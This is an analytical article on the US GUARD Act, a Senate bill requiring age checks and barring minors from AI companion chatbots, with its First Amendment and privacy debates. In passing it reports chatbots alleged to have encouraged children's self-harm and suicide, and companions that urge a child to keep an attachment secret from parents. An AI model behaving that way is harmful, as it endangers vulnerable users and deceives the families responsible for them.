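# Criticism of Josh Hawley's GUARD Act: free speech, age verification and effectiveness

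## What the GUARD Act would require, and what counts as an AI companion

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a U.S. Senate bill that would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship, romance or some other emotional tie with the user. Companies that offer them would have to verify that each user is an adult. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. GUARD stands for Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue. Civil-liberties groups, think tanks and the technology industry object that the term "AI companion" is vague, that the bill restricts constitutionally protected speech, that age checks endanger privacy, and that a ban would not make children safer.

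The date of those objections matters because the bill has had two versions. The one Hawley filed on 28 October 2025 (the introduced text) required an age check for every AI chatbot. On 30 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced it with a narrower one (the reported text), which requires age checks only for AI companions. Many critics wrote about the introduced text, and some of their objections no longer apply.

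### History and status

Hawley chairs the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which has spent much of the current Congress on harms to children online, as Mollenkamp reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). In September 2025, the subcommittee heard testimony from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's self-harm and suicides. Hawley introduced the bill six weeks later, and 19 other senators from both parties eventually cosponsored it.

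The committee approved the replacement text 22 to 0, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley said in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). In her office's statement, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and a lead sponsor, urged the leaders of both parties to move the bill quickly through the full Senate. Representatives Moore and Foushee sponsor a companion bill in the House, Duball notes in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

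The committee formally reported the bill on 11 May 2026, and it then went onto the Senate's calendar of measures awaiting floor action. *GUARD Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us, lists no later action, and there is no sign of a vote in either chamber since. The sponsors have also worked on other bills. In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By November an amendment to the annual defence bill included a bill by Hawley and Richard Durbin on lawsuits against platforms that facilitate child sexual abuse. Mollenkamp's account of that effort does not mention the GUARD Act. If the GUARD Act has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

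### The two texts compared

The official print of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) contains the introduced text, struck out, followed by the reported text. Both define an AI chatbot as software that takes open-ended input and gives adaptive answers that its makers have not fully predetermined.

| | Introduced text | Reported text |
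|---|---|---|
| Who must pass an age check | Every user of an AI chatbot | Every user of an AI companion |
| What an AI companion is | A chatbot with human-like answers, whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and does so through affection, emotional disclosures or a lasting character |
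| Disclosures, for all AI chatbots | That it is an AI, at the start and every 30 minutes; that it provides no medical, legal, financial or psychological services, at the start and regularly | The same, except that the AI notice comes only at the start of each conversation |
| Offence on sexual content | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct or presents it to them erotically |
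| Offence on violence | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors into suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 per violation or offence | $250,000 per violation or offence |

The act would impose duties on companies, not users, so a teenager who manages to get into a companion app would not be breaking the law. When the act takes effect, 180 days after enactment, a company would have to freeze existing accounts covered by the age-check rule and restore each one only after its user passes the check. It would also have to repeat the checks periodically. The company would have to block any user the check identifies as a minor from its AI companions, and neither text of the bill allows a parent to consent on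 the child's behalf.

The committee also narrowed the bill in less noticed ways. The introduced text applied to anyone who owned, operated or made available a chatbot, while the reported text applies only to those who make one publicly available to end consumers. Designing or developing a chatbot is no longer an offence in itself. The committee also removed the Attorney General's express power to issue subpoenas under the act.

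The disclosures and the two offences still apply to all AI chatbots, not only companions, and it is easy to confuse these rules with the age check. After the committee vote, Medill still described the bill as requiring all chatbots to verify their users' ages, which was true only of the introduced text.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

The definition of "AI companion" matters far more than it did in the bill as introduced, because it now determines when both the age check and the ban apply. The introduced text required a company to check everyone's age regardless of what it offered.

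To count as an AI companion, software must first be an AI chatbot. The bill excludes software whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and that is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified ...". Software that meets both conditions is exempt from the whole bill, including its disclosure requirements and offences. But "unable" is a strict standard. If a company builds a shopping assistant on a general language model and only instructs it to stick to shopping, a persistent user may still get it to talk about football or heartbreak. The wording leaves a court to decide whether such a tool counts as "unable" to respond on other topics.

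A chatbot outside that exception counts as a companion only if it behaves in a manner that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". This opening phrase governs the rest of the definition, but it is ambiguous. One sympathetic exchange might be enough if "sustained" describes only the relationship, but not if it also describes the emotional interaction.

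The chatbot must also fit one of two descriptions. Under the first, it either "exhibits persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" towards the user or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The disclosure criterion is odd, since it depends on what the user says as much as on what the company built. Under the second, the chatbot both presents at least one lasting identity or persona and "holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity", so a product name and logo are not enough.

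The introduced definition covered a chatbot that "is designed to" encourage emotional interaction, which gave courts some guidance to consider the developer's purpose. The reported definition drops that guidance and depends on what the chatbot does, so a chatbot can count as an AI companion even if the company never set out to sell companionship. The reported text defines seven terms, but not "sustained", "emotional disclosures" or "social entity". The committee also did not issue a written report, where it would normally explain its choice of words.

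### Four hard cases

If a 16-year-old tells a general assistant such as ChatGPT about her grandmother's death and it replies with sympathy, she has made an emotional disclosure and the assistant has responded to it. The narrow-purpose exception would not apply, because a general assistant will discuss almost anything. Whether the assistant counts as an AI companion then depends on the opening phrase of the definition. The company could fairly argue that a few kind paragraphs do not simulate anything sustained. That argument is weaker if the assistant stores what she wrote and asks a month later how she is coping.

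The definition also classifies whole chatbots rather than individual conversations, and it sets no threshold for how many users or exchanges turn an assistant into a companion. If a court decided that enough grieving teenagers had turned an assistant into a companion, the company would have to verify the age of everyone who used it, including adults who wanted help with a spreadsheet. That would restore much of the scope of the bill as introduced. The wording does not settle this case, which affects far more people than any of the other three.

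The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, warned in its article on the reported text that a customer-service bot might meet the definition because it tries to respond to a customer's frustration. The bill addresses this concern better than EFF suggests. A bot that can handle only orders and refunds fits the narrow-purpose exception, however sympathetic it sounds, provided its answers count as "contextualized replies". A bot that will also chat about other things loses the exception, but apologising for a late parcel is very different from simulating a relationship. The concern is stronger where a company gives its bot a name, a personality and a memory of the customer.

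Whether the bill covers a video game character depends partly on the technology behind it. A character who speaks only scripted lines is not an AI chatbot, since the developer has predetermined everything it can say. A character that uses a language model to answer whatever the player types is an AI chatbot unless it can talk only about the game. If it can discuss other subjects, it plainly has a lasting persona and presents itself as a fictional character, but the opening phrase of the definition of an AI companion may still exclude it. A shopkeeper who sells the player a sword does not simulate a meaningful relationship, whereas a sidekick who travels with the player for 40 hours, remembers old quarrels and declares loyalty very likely does. Even then, a studio could argue that the sidekick's relationship is with the player's character and not with "the user". The bill has no separate exemption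 for games, so studios would be relying on arguments of this kind.

The last example also comes from EFF. A parent on military deployment sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a young child. If the storyteller is part of a service that a company offers to the public, keeps one character and talks with the child night after night, it fits the definition very closely. A company might argue that storytelling is a narrow purpose, but that argument looks weak because stories can be about anything.

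EFF wrote that such families would face age checks before they or their children could use the service. The reported text goes further, requiring the company to refuse access once the check identifies the child as a minor, whatever the parent wants. A parent could still pass the check and hand the tablet to the child, because the company's duty to exclude a minor begins only when its own process has identified one. The bill also doesn't cover a parent who runs a storyteller privately on their own computer, because they aren't offering it to the public.

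### Unclear terms and large fines

Critics predict that a cautious company, unsure whether its product is an AI companion, will shut minors out or remove whatever makes the product resemble a companion, such as its memory, persona or warmth. A company that wrongly decides its product is not a companion risks a fine for each violation, while one that errs in the other direction loses some teenage users. EFF expected the introduced text to lead companies to censor whole topics, block everyone under 18 or check everybody's identity. It predicted that under the reported text, small developers in particular might block younger users, disable conversational features or never build certain tools. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Reason Foundation, two free-market think tanks, share the concern about unclear terms and small firms.

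EFF's argument here is based on incentives, and it offers no data on how companies have behaved under comparable rules, but the incentives are real. The bill has no exemption for small firms, so the $250,000 maximum is the same for a two-person studio as for Google. It treats each violation as separate but does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted every account without an age check, a developer with 100 such accounts would face up to $25 million. The Attorney General would have to go to court to obtain any of that money, but a developer deciding whether to launch a product is likely to consider the maximum.

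The complaint about vagueness is strongest against the duties to check ages and exclude minors, because those duties depend on the term "AI companion" and do not require knowledge or recklessness. A developer who honestly believed that its product was not a companion could still owe the penalty. The complaint is much weaker against the two offences, which do not use the term and which a company commits only if it knows what its chatbot is doing or recklessly disregards it.

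The sponsors' best reply is that they rewrote the bill. The introduced text required companies to check every chatbot user's age, and EFF could plausibly claim that it covered search-engine summaries and research tools. The reported text drops that general duty and applies only to chatbots that involve a simulated relationship or emotional interaction. EFF says the change addresses some of its broadest concerns, but that the narrower definition is still unclear at the margins. That seems about right for games and service bots. For general assistants, "margins" may understate the problem, since hundreds of millions of people use them and many confide in them.

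The committee also limited what the Attorney General can do by regulation. The introduced text allowed any regulations necessary to carry out the act. Under the reported text, the Attorney General may not impose requirements that the act does not expressly authorise, or regulate AI systems beyond the act's obligations and offences. This should calm fears that a future administration would stretch the law into general control of chatbots. It is less help to developers who want to know whether their product counts as an AI companion. The Attorney General could clarify the definition by regulation but would not have to, and the act would take effect after 180 days either way. Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating whether "sustained" applies to emotional interaction, and whether an occasional emotional exchange is enough to make a whole product an AI companion.

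Critics have overstated who can seek fines under the act. EFF described the introduced text's fines as enforceable by "every state AG", and its article on the reported text again says that both federal and state officials can enforce them. In both texts, a state attorney general may sue only for injunctive relief, a court order to stop the violation. The law firm Covington also reads the reported text as allowing both state and federal attorneys general to seek injunctions, but only the US Attorney General to pursue civil penalties. A small developer would therefore not face fifty separate claims for $250,000 under this act, but it would still have reason to fear a lawsuit from a distant state, because defending one costs money and losing one could take the product offline.

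NetChoice, a technology trade association, has called the bill a "wholesale ban on AI use", but the reported text lets adults use companions after passing an age check and lets minors use any chatbot that is not a companion. The introduced text also barred minors only from companions, although its definition was loose enough that cautious companies might have blocked them from much else. NetChoice's description would be more accurate if courts read "emotional interaction" so broadly that every general assistant counted as a companion, since minors would then have only narrow-purpose tools.

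## Whether the bill would violate the First Amendment

The First Amendment bars Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Critics of the GUARD Act argue that chatbot output is speech and that minors have a right to receive it. They also argue that courts must apply their strictest test because the bill singles out chatbots by the content of their output, and that the bill fails this test because less restrictive measures exist. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, made this argument in Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, and his colleague Corbin Barthold defended it at length in *AI + 1A* (2026). NetChoice (2026) made similar points in a letter to the Judiciary Committee. All three addressed the bill as introduced. Jung overstated the ban, which never covered chatbots in general.

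The most detailed reply is *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer disputes most of these steps, but he is defending chatbot laws in general, and the ones he recommends differ from this bill. He would require user accounts, age checks, parental oversight and published safety data, but he does not recommend a ban.

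### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Jung points out that courts already treat written words, music, computer code and video games as speech, and that chatbots produce the same kinds of material. But no person composes a chatbot's reply. Barthold responds that the company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets training goals and decides what the model should refuse to write. Barthold adds that even if nobody counted as the speaker, the reader would still have a right to receive the words.

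His editorial argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. Thayer stresses that the majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI decide which posts are hateful.

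Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, took up Barrett's doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide, and the company asked Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The ruling is a weak precedent, although Thayer treats it as a sign of where the courts are heading. Conway left the question open at an early stage of the case. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree.

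A newer ruling gives supporters another argument. In August 2026 a judge in California refused to block SB 976, a state law on addictive social media feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). A companion that returns whatever affection its user seeks also resembles a mirror, but it produces new sentences within limits its maker has set on tone, persona and forbidden topics, whereas a feed arranges existing posts. Those limits resemble the content standards that mattered in *Moody*. A company that trained its model to be affectionate can credibly claim that this was an expressive choice, although the same claim could hurt it in a lawsuit like Garcia's.

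Thayer also rejects the comparison between chatbots and bookshops, arguing that no librarian encourages a child to fall in love and keep it from their parents. That is a serious reason to regulate companion chatbots, but it concerns the effect of their words and does not show that the words aren't speech. Barthold similarly answers the claim that a chatbot is merely a defective product by arguing that a book is a product too, and that a law against its dangerous ideas would still be a law about speech. Courts seem more likely than not to accept that companion conversations are speech, though no appeals court appears to have decided the question.

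### Whether minors have a right to receive it

Barthold's best precedent for a reader's right is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a federal law, the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it limited the addressee's rights, not those of the foreign publisher. By that logic, an American can have a right to read something even if its source, such as a piece of software, has no constitutional rights.

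The Supreme Court considered whether that right extends to children in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a challenge to a California law restricting the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Court held that the games were protected speech and that minors have substantial First Amendment rights. A state may restrict minors' access to sexual material that is obscene for them, but it has no general power to shield them from ideas it considers unsuitable. The Court refused to create a new exception for violence and found that the games' interactivity made no difference. Because the law restricted games based on their content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California failed this test, partly because it could not show that the games harmed minors.

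Thayer replies that a chatbot is no "modern public square", the phrase the Supreme Court used for social media when it struck down a law barring sex offenders from it. People don't use companions to petition senators or debate neighbours, and Thayer likens a chatbot to an interactive search engine or a child's diary. Chatbots do differ from social media in this way, but that does not defeat the critics' claim, because the games in *Brown* were not public squares either, and a ban on diaries would also face a First Amendment challenge.

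Thayer's argument from parental authority is stronger. He quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's dissenting view in *Brown* that the founding generation recognised no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. If the present Court moved towards that view, laws requiring parental consent would be much easier to defend. The GUARD Act would benefit less, because it bars minors from AI companions even when their parents approve, and so overrides the parental authority that Thomas's view supports.

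### Whether the ban depends on content

Much of the dispute over the ban is about whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applies. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law, which restricts speech because of its subject or message. They apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise at night. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs only an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

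Jung calls the ban content-based because the introduced text covered chatbots designed for friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The critics can make the same argument about the reported text, because a judge has to read what a chatbot wrote to decide whether it shows "affection or attachment". A 15-year-old can use a chatbot that only explains algebra, but the company may have to block her if the chatbot also keeps saying it missed her.

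The sponsors could answer that the bill regulates what the software does, which is simulate a relationship, regardless of the topics discussed. The definition's reference to a lasting persona best supports that argument, since a persona is arguably a design feature, but a chatbot presents its persona largely through what it writes.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) offers another way to avoid strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. They added that Congress would have passed the law solely to prevent data collection, even if it also had a reason related to content. Thayer concludes that a law with a sufficient content-neutral purpose may avoid strict scrutiny. The GUARD Act has no obvious purpose of that kind. In the findings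 of the reported text, Congress would declare that companions disseminate harmful or sexually explicit content and "manipulate emotions". Both complaints mainly concern what the chatbots tell children.

Thayer himself advises legislators to avoid content-based rules. He expects a court to treat an age-check law that covers every chatbot as content-neutral and to apply intermediate scrutiny. The bill as introduced came close to that design because it required age checks for every chatbot user. The committee then narrowed the requirement to companion chatbots. That answers complaints about breadth, but it may strengthen the objection that the bill is content-based, because the duty to check ages now depends on what a chatbot says.

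Restoring the introduced text would not solve the problem. Its age checks would cover homework help and spreadsheet advice, which could burden more speech than necessary even under the easier test. Its ban applied only to AI companions, so it would still have faced the objection that it was content-based.

### Whether less restrictive measures would do

The critics disagree about whether the government has a compelling interest. Jung accepts that protecting minors' physical and psychological well-being arguably qualifies. Barthold doubts that the state has a compelling interest in limiting minors to speech that legislators consider emotionally safe. In both versions of the bill, Congress would declare the interest compelling, but judges decide that for themselves.

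Jung and Barthold agree that the ban goes too far. Jung proposes parental controls, or a duty to stop models from having sexual conversations with young users. *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, from the free-market think tank R Street, also puts parents' choices first. Barthold suggests requiring proof of age only when a user requests material that minors have no right to see. He adds that teenagers use companions for harmless role-play, religious discussion and ordinary chat, which the ban would cut off.

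These alternatives work well if particular messages cause the harm. The sponsors' best response is that the relationship itself is harmful, and a filter for explicit content doesn't help a 13-year-old who has come to depend on software that says it loves her. But Congress must then show that this harm is real and widespread enough to justify excluding every minor, including 17-year-olds whose parents have no objection. Requiring parental consent is an obvious, less restrictive alternative.

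### The age check and the two readings of Paxton

The most important precedent on making adults prove their age is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so Texas could keep it from them. Justice Thomas reasoned for the majority that this power includes the ordinary means of using it, such as requiring proof of age. Adults do have a right to the material, but the Court considered the burden on them incidental and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

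NetChoice and Barthold read *Paxton* narrowly, as a rule about sexual material that is obscene for minors. Barthold notes that the Court preserved the older rule for fully protected speech, under which burdens face strict scrutiny just as bans do. An AI companion's conversation about school or loneliness is not obscene, so on this reading *Paxton* supports the GUARD Act only as it applies to sexual content.

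Thayer reads the opinion broadly, to mean that where the government may restrict a product or service in the physical world, it may restrict the digital equivalent. He points to the opinion's examples of accepted age checks, including those for alcohol, tattoos, handgun licences and voter registration. But he concedes that lawmakers must first identify a traditional power that the check would serve, and suggests the power to protect child consumers from unfair or deceptive practices.

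That concession brings the two readings closer, because under both the age check needs a valid restriction to enforce. Texas already had one when it passed its law, but Congress would be relying on the companion ban, whose validity is in dispute. Consumer deception is also an awkward basis for the ban, because the bill separately requires every chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, and the ban would exclude minors even from a companion that deceived nobody.

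John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objects that the check would take away adults' anonymity. In Blaze Media's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026), he asks whether a woman in an abusive relationship would still seek advice from a chatbot if she had to identify herself first. Coleman wrote after the committee vote, but the fines and offences he describes come from the introduced text. His example is also weaker under the reported text, which would require the check only if the chatbot she used counted as a companion. However, people are likely to share their most private thoughts with companions.

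Thayer answers that the right to anonymity mainly protects people from retaliation or ostracism by other people, and that neither threatens someone talking to a machine. But the woman in Coleman's example fears that a record connecting her name to her questions might reach someone else, which Thayer's answer overlooks. The strength of this objection depends on how much identifying information the age check leaves behind.

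### What courts have decided about similar laws

No court appears to have ruled yet on a state law restricting minors' use of chatbots. The nearest case is a July 2026 challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a Minnesota law against AI tools that digitally undress people, a law that Mike Masnick called overbroad in Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* stories. Rulings on social media and app stores are a better guide, but they support different conclusions.

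In April 2026 NetChoice told the Judiciary Committee that it had permanently blocked age-verification laws in Ohio, Arkansas and Louisiana. Within two months, a divided Sixth Circuit panel reversed the decision blocking the Ohio law, which requires parental consent before a child under 16 opens a social media account. Each of the three judges in the case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), wrote separately. The majority held that NetChoice had not shown the law to be unconstitutional on its face, as Ravia and Hammer explain in *Sixth Circuit Upholds Ohio's Parental Notification Social Media Law* (2026). Judge Eric Clay also concluded that NetChoice was not the right party to argue for the rights of child users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026).

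Under that reasoning, a trade association that challenged the whole GUARD Act before it took effect might also fail, and teenagers or individual companies might have to bring narrower cases. The Ohio dispute is not over. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that NetChoice previewed a petition to the Supreme Court in October.

Texas has won the most useful rulings for supporters of age checks. Its App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, comparing it to a law that makes every bookshop check ages at the door, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Won't Block Texas App Store Age Verification Law*. He applied strict scrutiny, but in June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, put his ruling on hold. It found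 that the law probably regulates commercial speech at most, because app listings propose transactions, and that Texas therefore needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its goals, as 600 Camp's *Apps, Speech, and Commerce* (2026) explains. On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to step in, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court lets Texas enforce app download age verification law* (2026).

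The commercial-speech argument does not apply easily to AI companions. An app listing invites someone to download a product, but a conversation about a bad day at school proposes no transaction, even if the user pays for the service. The Texas case is more relevant to whether a law can be enforced during a lawsuit. In 2025, the Supreme Court also let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional but found that NetChoice had not met the high threshold for emergency relief, according to Particle.news' *Supreme Court Lets Mississippi Enforce Social Media Age-Verification Law*. The GUARD Act could likewise be in force for years before the courts decided whether it was constitutional.

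Trial judges elsewhere have continued to block such laws. In February 2026 a federal court in Virginia relied partly on *Moody* when it blocked the state's daily time limits on minors' social media use under the First Amendment, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). In June a federal judge in Nebraska blocked age-verification and parental-consent rules because they probably violated the rights of users and companies. The judge left in place a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The measures critics prefer look much more like that dashboard than like the companion ban.

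### The disclosures

The bill's disclosure rules would compel companies to speak, which the First Amendment also restricts. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Thayer expects rules that make an AI identify itself to pass this test. Barthold would confine the lenient test to commercial advertising and considers a notice in every chat excessive, but he accepts that "I am not a human" is factual and uncontroversial. The reported text drops the reminder every 30 minutes, which was the easiest part to challenge as burdensome.

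The notice about professional services is more vulnerable. A company whose chatbot explains blood-test results might dispute that it provides no medical services, and telling users to consult a licensed professional is advice rather than a statement of fact. In November 2025 a federal judge in Colorado blocked a requirement that social media companies give minors information about the platforms' purported health effects, finding that it would probably fail strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). The GUARD Act's notice is less contentious, but it does more than identify the speaker as a machine.

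In both texts, these provisions forbid a chatbot to represent itself as a licensed professional. They do not ban legal, medical, financial or psychological advice, although NetChoice called them a "speech ban" on it. Barthold agrees that a well-drafted law could prohibit false claims of licensure.

### The offences and the severability clause

The critics' case is weakest against the offence on sexual content. Jung accepts that sexually explicit output to minors is probably unprotected, and Barthold considers a comparable rule in a Michigan bill acceptable after *Paxton*. Some doubt remains about borderline cases, because the offence covers erotic descriptions of sexual conduct even if the work has serious literary value for older teenagers, a factor courts consider when they decide what is obscene for minors.

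Barthold is "completely open" to the idea that a law against persuading minors to kill themselves could survive strict scrutiny, but he worries about vague verbs such as "encourage". Coleman also objects to "encourage" and "promote", which the committee replaced with narrower verbs.

That makes the offence easier to defend than Arkansas's Act 901, which barred social media features that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to the platform. Soliciting a child's suicide is a far narrower category than designing any feature that might contribute to one. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the Arkansas law in December 2025 as a content-based restriction, according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reported that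 he also found it prohibited too much protected speech.

The offences may still affect adults. They apply to all chatbots, and Barthold argues that any rule protecting only minors pushes a company to find out which of its users are minors. A company that runs a general assistant could respond by checking everyone's age, or by refusing sexual and suicide-related requests from all users.

The committee also added a severability clause, so that the rest of the act stays in force if a court strikes down one part or one application of it. A judge could exempt general assistants from the ban but leave it in force for dedicated companion apps. If a court struck down the whole ban, the age check would have nothing left to enforce, but the disclosure requirements and both offences could remain in force.

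## What age checks would cost in privacy, and whether they work

Suppose a 30-year-old woman uses a companion app under a nickname, and the company knows only that nickname and her email address. When the act took effect, she would lose access until she proved she was an adult, and she would later have to prove it again. If she used the app without an account, she would have to open one, because the reported text requires every AI companion user to have one.

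She would face none of this when using a chatbot that is not a companion. Some critics missed that change. Four days after the committee vote, Brown wrote in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread ID Checks Online* (2026) that anyone using an AI chatbot would have to prove their identity, but that was true only of the bill as introduced. The article also quotes Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who called the bill a "Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". That warning is much more plausible if courts treat general assistants as companions.

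### The permitted methods

The GUARD Act would require a company to use a method, or a combination of methods, that can determine "with reasonable certainty" whether a user is an adult. Asking the user to tick a box or type a birth date would not be enough. The company also could not treat someone as an adult just because they share a device or an internet address with a known adult. The bill lists several acceptable kinds of evidence and also allows "any other commercially reasonable method".

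| Method | What the company relies on | Who could learn what |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A passport, driving licence or similar document | The company or its contractor sees her name, birth date and photograph |
| Bank or card account | Age information her bank took from her identity document | The company may learn her name, and the bank may learn which service asked |
| Operating-system or app-store account | Age information the provider took from her identity document | The company may need only a yes or no, but the provider may learn which app asked |
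| Another reasonable method, such as a facial age estimate | A selfie or short video | The company or its contractor sees her face but doesn't need her name |

Checking documents or verified accounts is age verification. In age estimation, software infers a likely age from a face, a voice or behaviour, without an identity document. EFF objects that the permitted methods are still tied to a user's real-world identity. That is true of the documents and accounts the bill names, but EFF overlooks the bill's final category. Facial estimation would probably qualify under that category, at least if the company sent doubtful cases to a second check. However, the bill doesn't specify how much certainty counts as "reasonable certainty", and a company worried about fines might ask for documents even where a selfie would be enough.

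The committee made such two-stage checks practical by dropping a rule in the introduced text that required every user to go through every measure the company used. Under that rule, a company that wanted documents only in doubtful cases would have had to demand them from everyone. For an adult who would rather not upload a passport, dropping it may be the most valuable change in the section on age checks.

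Supporters also point out that companies already check ages. Thayer cites OpenAI, which has started to predict ChatGPT users' ages, and argues that better technology has made checks far less burdensome than in the 1990s. Character.AI, the company in the Garcia case, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s and introduce age checks.

Systems that predict age from behaviour would not necessarily satisfy the bill. It requires the check when a user opens her account, before there is any behaviour to analyse. For an existing account, the company could analyse old conversations. The user would not have to provide an identity document, but software would search her most private chats for clues about her age.

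### Stores of identity data

NetChoice warned in its letter on the introduced text that age checks would create a "honeypot" of personal information for criminals. EFF argued that hackers have repeatedly breached the contractors that carry out such checks. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The contractor held the images because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. A company can therefore accumulate a dangerous store of documents even if it asks for them only when users dispute an initial decision about their age.

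NetChoice's other example is weaker. It claimed that security experts hacked the European Union's new age-verification app in two minutes and that the app left users' data at risk, but it did not describe the flaw or show that anyone had stolen data. The app is also a poor example of a honeypot, because its designers meant it to store proof of age on the user's own phone. In such a system, an organisation that has already seen the user's identity document signs a digital statement that she is over 18. Her phone sends the statement to a website, which checks the signature and need not learn her name or birth date. A badly built app can still leak data or let one person use another's proof. The GUARD Act would probably permit this method but would not require companies to offer it.

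The sponsors reply mainly by pointing to the bill's limits on data. Companies may collect only the data they need, must encrypt it in transit, may not sell or share it, and must delete it once they no longer reasonably need it. The committee applied these duties directly to contractors and barred companies from hiring contractors based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Breaking these rules carries the same maximum fine as failing to check ages. Neither version of the bill tells companies to send the data to the government, so neither supports NetChoice's prediction that "government bureaucrats" would sift through it.

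The bill sets no deadline for deleting age-verification data. A company may keep the data for as long as it reasonably needs them to verify adulthood "or maintain compliance with this Act". A cautious lawyer could read that as permission to keep a copy of a driving licence for years, in case the Attorney General asks for proof of the check. The bill does not say whether a record that the user passed would be enough proof.

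The ban on sharing has the opposite problem, because it has no exceptions. If a contractor's yes-or-no result counts as age-verification data, the contractor could not lawfully pass it to the company that hired it. A court would probably avoid that absurd outcome, but Congress could easily fix the wording. The bill also doesn't say what a company should do if a court orders it to hand over a user's data. A user whose licence leaked could not sue under the act, which leaves enforcement to federal and state attorneys general. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat on the committee, voted for the bill, but Brown reported that he had first raised privacy and security risks and suggested that the age checks might need fine-tuning.

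### Named chats, repeat checks and people without documents

EFF's most distinctive worry is that a company could link every conversation to a verified name. The bill's data limits cover age-verification data but not the conversations. A company could reduce the risk by having a contractor check the user's document and report only whether she is an adult, but the bill does not require this. How much privacy a user would lose depends on what the company already knows about her. A subscriber who pays by credit card has usually given her name already. A woman who goes by a nickname has more to lose, especially if she has told her AI companion about her marriage or her health.

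Repeat checks make this harder to avoid. EFF argued that a company must either keep the identity data or collect them again, and that both are risky. The reported text still requires periodic checks but sets no interval. The requirement is odd because adults do not become minors, so a second check can only show that the first was wrong or that someone else now uses the account. EFF's objection applies to documents and selfies, but less to a verified app-store account, which can confirm the user's age again without a new document. Congress could reduce the privacy risk by requiring a second check only when there are signs that someone else is using the account.

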